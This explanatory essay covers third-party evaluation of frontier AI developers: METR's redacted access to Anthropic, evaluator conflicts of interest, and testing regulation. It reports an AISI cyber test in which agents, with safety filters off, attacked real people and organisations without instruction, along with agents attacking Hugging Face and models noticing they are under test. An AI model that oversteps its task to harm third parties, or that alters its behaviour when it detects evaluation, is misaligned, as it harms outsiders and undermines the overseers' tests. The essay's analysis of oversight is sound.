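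The October assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models also covered Mythos 5.2, under the name "Model 3 Early". This time METR saw records of training, computing power and staffing, which no test through an API could have revealed. The project was still small for a company with thousands of employees. It took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

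In return, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains this reasoning more fully. The company says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators and have them publish their conclusions. The safety argument for withholding information from the public is reasonable, because publishing a faster way to train models could speed up every competitor. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more for a given redaction.

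Anthropic has since gone further, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

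### What a verdict without evidence is worth

A reader who can't see the evidence has to judge the evaluator instead. How far a verdict should change the reader's mind depends on how often the evaluator would reach it if it were true and how often if it were false:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{verdict})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{verdict})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{false})}$$

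Suppose a reader thinks a company's models are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A careful evaluator would call safe models safe 90% of the time and unsafe ones safe 30% of the time. If this evaluator calls the company's models safe, the reader should be 75% confident that they are. If the evaluator were equally likely to call safe models safe but called unsafe ones safe 60% of the time, the reader should be only 60% confident. Nobody knows these rates for METR or any other AI evaluator, because the truth has later come out in few cases.

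Readers of the October assessment can infer that people who saw the internal records thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that fit poorly with Anthropic's own public statements. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

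Readers can't check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. This matters because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same records.

Readers also cannot tell whether the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it is. He may be right, but evidence can be highly informative because it complicates a conclusion, not only because it supports one. Cotra works at METR, but she had not seen the unredacted report when she concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, so on this point she was in much the same position as any other reader.

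Redactions can also make companies hard to compare. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's account, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR published. A company that approved more evidence than another could look worse only because it had been more open.

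It's also unclear who checks that the secrecy is necessary. Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A second evaluator or a government could examine both the hidden evidence and the reasons for hiding it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the full report, and it would stay private as long as they kept it confidential.

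### When the test does the harm

More access also creates risks, because testers have to let a model try things to find out what it can do. In July 2026 AISI was running a cyber challenge in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Agents had been taking action against real people and organisations without being told to. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later.

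AISI had run the challenge 122 times across several models, and agents did this in 10 of those runs, or about 8%. If every run carried that risk, a tester who ran the challenge only ten times would have a 57% chance of at least one such incident:

$$1-(1-0.082)^{10}\approx 0.57$$

Testers often need many more than ten runs to measure a success rate well. They also turn off safeguards to see a model's full ability, as OpenAI had done before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Without those safeguards, testers need another way to contain the agents. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, login credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown.

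AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced that by 1 October the institute was ready to resume most of its testing. AISI had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Britain's NCSC helped with this work, and AISI says more remains to be done.

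OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating on 1 September, while the highest-risk tests were paused. AISI published its support for that rating only after testing had resumed. Governments that rely on one testing body can end up knowing less about new models when that body has to stop testing.

The new controls also make the tests less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. An agent without it can't look up a manual or download code for a known exploit, as on Zero Energy. It also can't find passwords that people have published by accident, which is how the agents that attacked Hugging Face got some of their access. In these respects, a test on a closed network will tend to underestimate an attacker.

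Testers could copy manuals and exploit code onto the closed network, or allow connections to a short list of websites. Either would make the test somewhat more realistic, but the agent could infer the intended route of attack from what the testers chose to include. An agent that finds most of the internet missing may also conclude that it's in a test, which could change its behaviour in ways that are hard to correct for.

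Attackers can also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* includes a notice from August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But if an evaluator holds a company's training secrets, attackers have a second place to steal them from, so a company can have good security reasons to limit access even if it has nothing embarrassing to hide.

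### What is required and what is voluntary

The US federal government asks for tests of AI models but doesn't require them. President Trump ordered a testing framework on 2 June 2026, and the White House finished it by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers cybersecurity assessments of leading models before wider release. Those assessments would not reveal whether AI is speeding up a company's research.

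Anthropic says that it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with evaluators does not by itself specify what they may see. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, who thinks the companies' efforts are good but objects that they are "only based on their goodwill".

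The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets developers do this themselves. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for large-scale risks. A company can skip this if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused.

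California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to disclose information but does not require testing. Before it passed, companies published safety policies voluntarily, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so. The law requires large developers to publish such a policy, including their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none.

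Under the California law, a developer that redacts the documents it has to publish must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions later. But the rule applies to the developer's own documents, so it wouldn't cover a report by METR.

None of these rules gave METR a right to the internal records it saw at Anthropic.

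### Are the evaluators too close?

METR would be more convincing if it had fewer connections to the people it assesses. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says plainly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify many METR staff under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit a company if they have lived with or dated the people they are auditing.

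Curi reports similar concerns about the Hugging Face investigation. One of the lead outside investigators is married to a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former company staff are well suited to the work. Someone who has never trained a large model might indeed not know which records to ask for. But that expertise doesn't remove the conflicts, and METR could assign people without close ties to the company concerned.

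The financial objections are more mixed. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free tokens, which Gyges counts as payment because tokens are what the companies sell. Tokens spent on testing a company's model are a form of access to it, but METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it money.

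Gyges also points to $10 million that METR received from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but can't prove it. METR has other donors and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to survive without any one company's goodwill.

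METR's conduct gives some reason to trust it. In May it publicly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it said Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company said it had not reached. METR employees have also spent three weeks each attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses in both. However, METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. That could be a sign of leniency, but a strict evaluator might also criticise the details and accept the conclusion if it was right.

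The best argument for close access is that some questions can't be answered without it. For example, Anthropic was less certain in its private risk report than in its public one. An evaluator with no ties to the company and no access would have had only the public report, and couldn't have discovered the difference by testing through an API.

Personal ties matter most when the evidence is hidden. Anyone can rerun the nanoGPT speedrun to check the result, whatever ties METR's staff might have to AI companies, but nobody outside can rerun the October assessment. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a related point about METR's new access, saying that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

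Where the work can't be public, a second team could repeat it in private. Suppose each team would miss a serious problem 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they rely on the same company records and share the same assumptions, that figure could be close to 30%, so the second team should have different backgrounds and funders. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture comes from outside the small field of AI safety research, but it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

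Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but six people working in its offices on its equipment do depend on it operationally. This dependence already mattered in the October assessment, when Anthropic dropped the planned check on how it divides its computing power.
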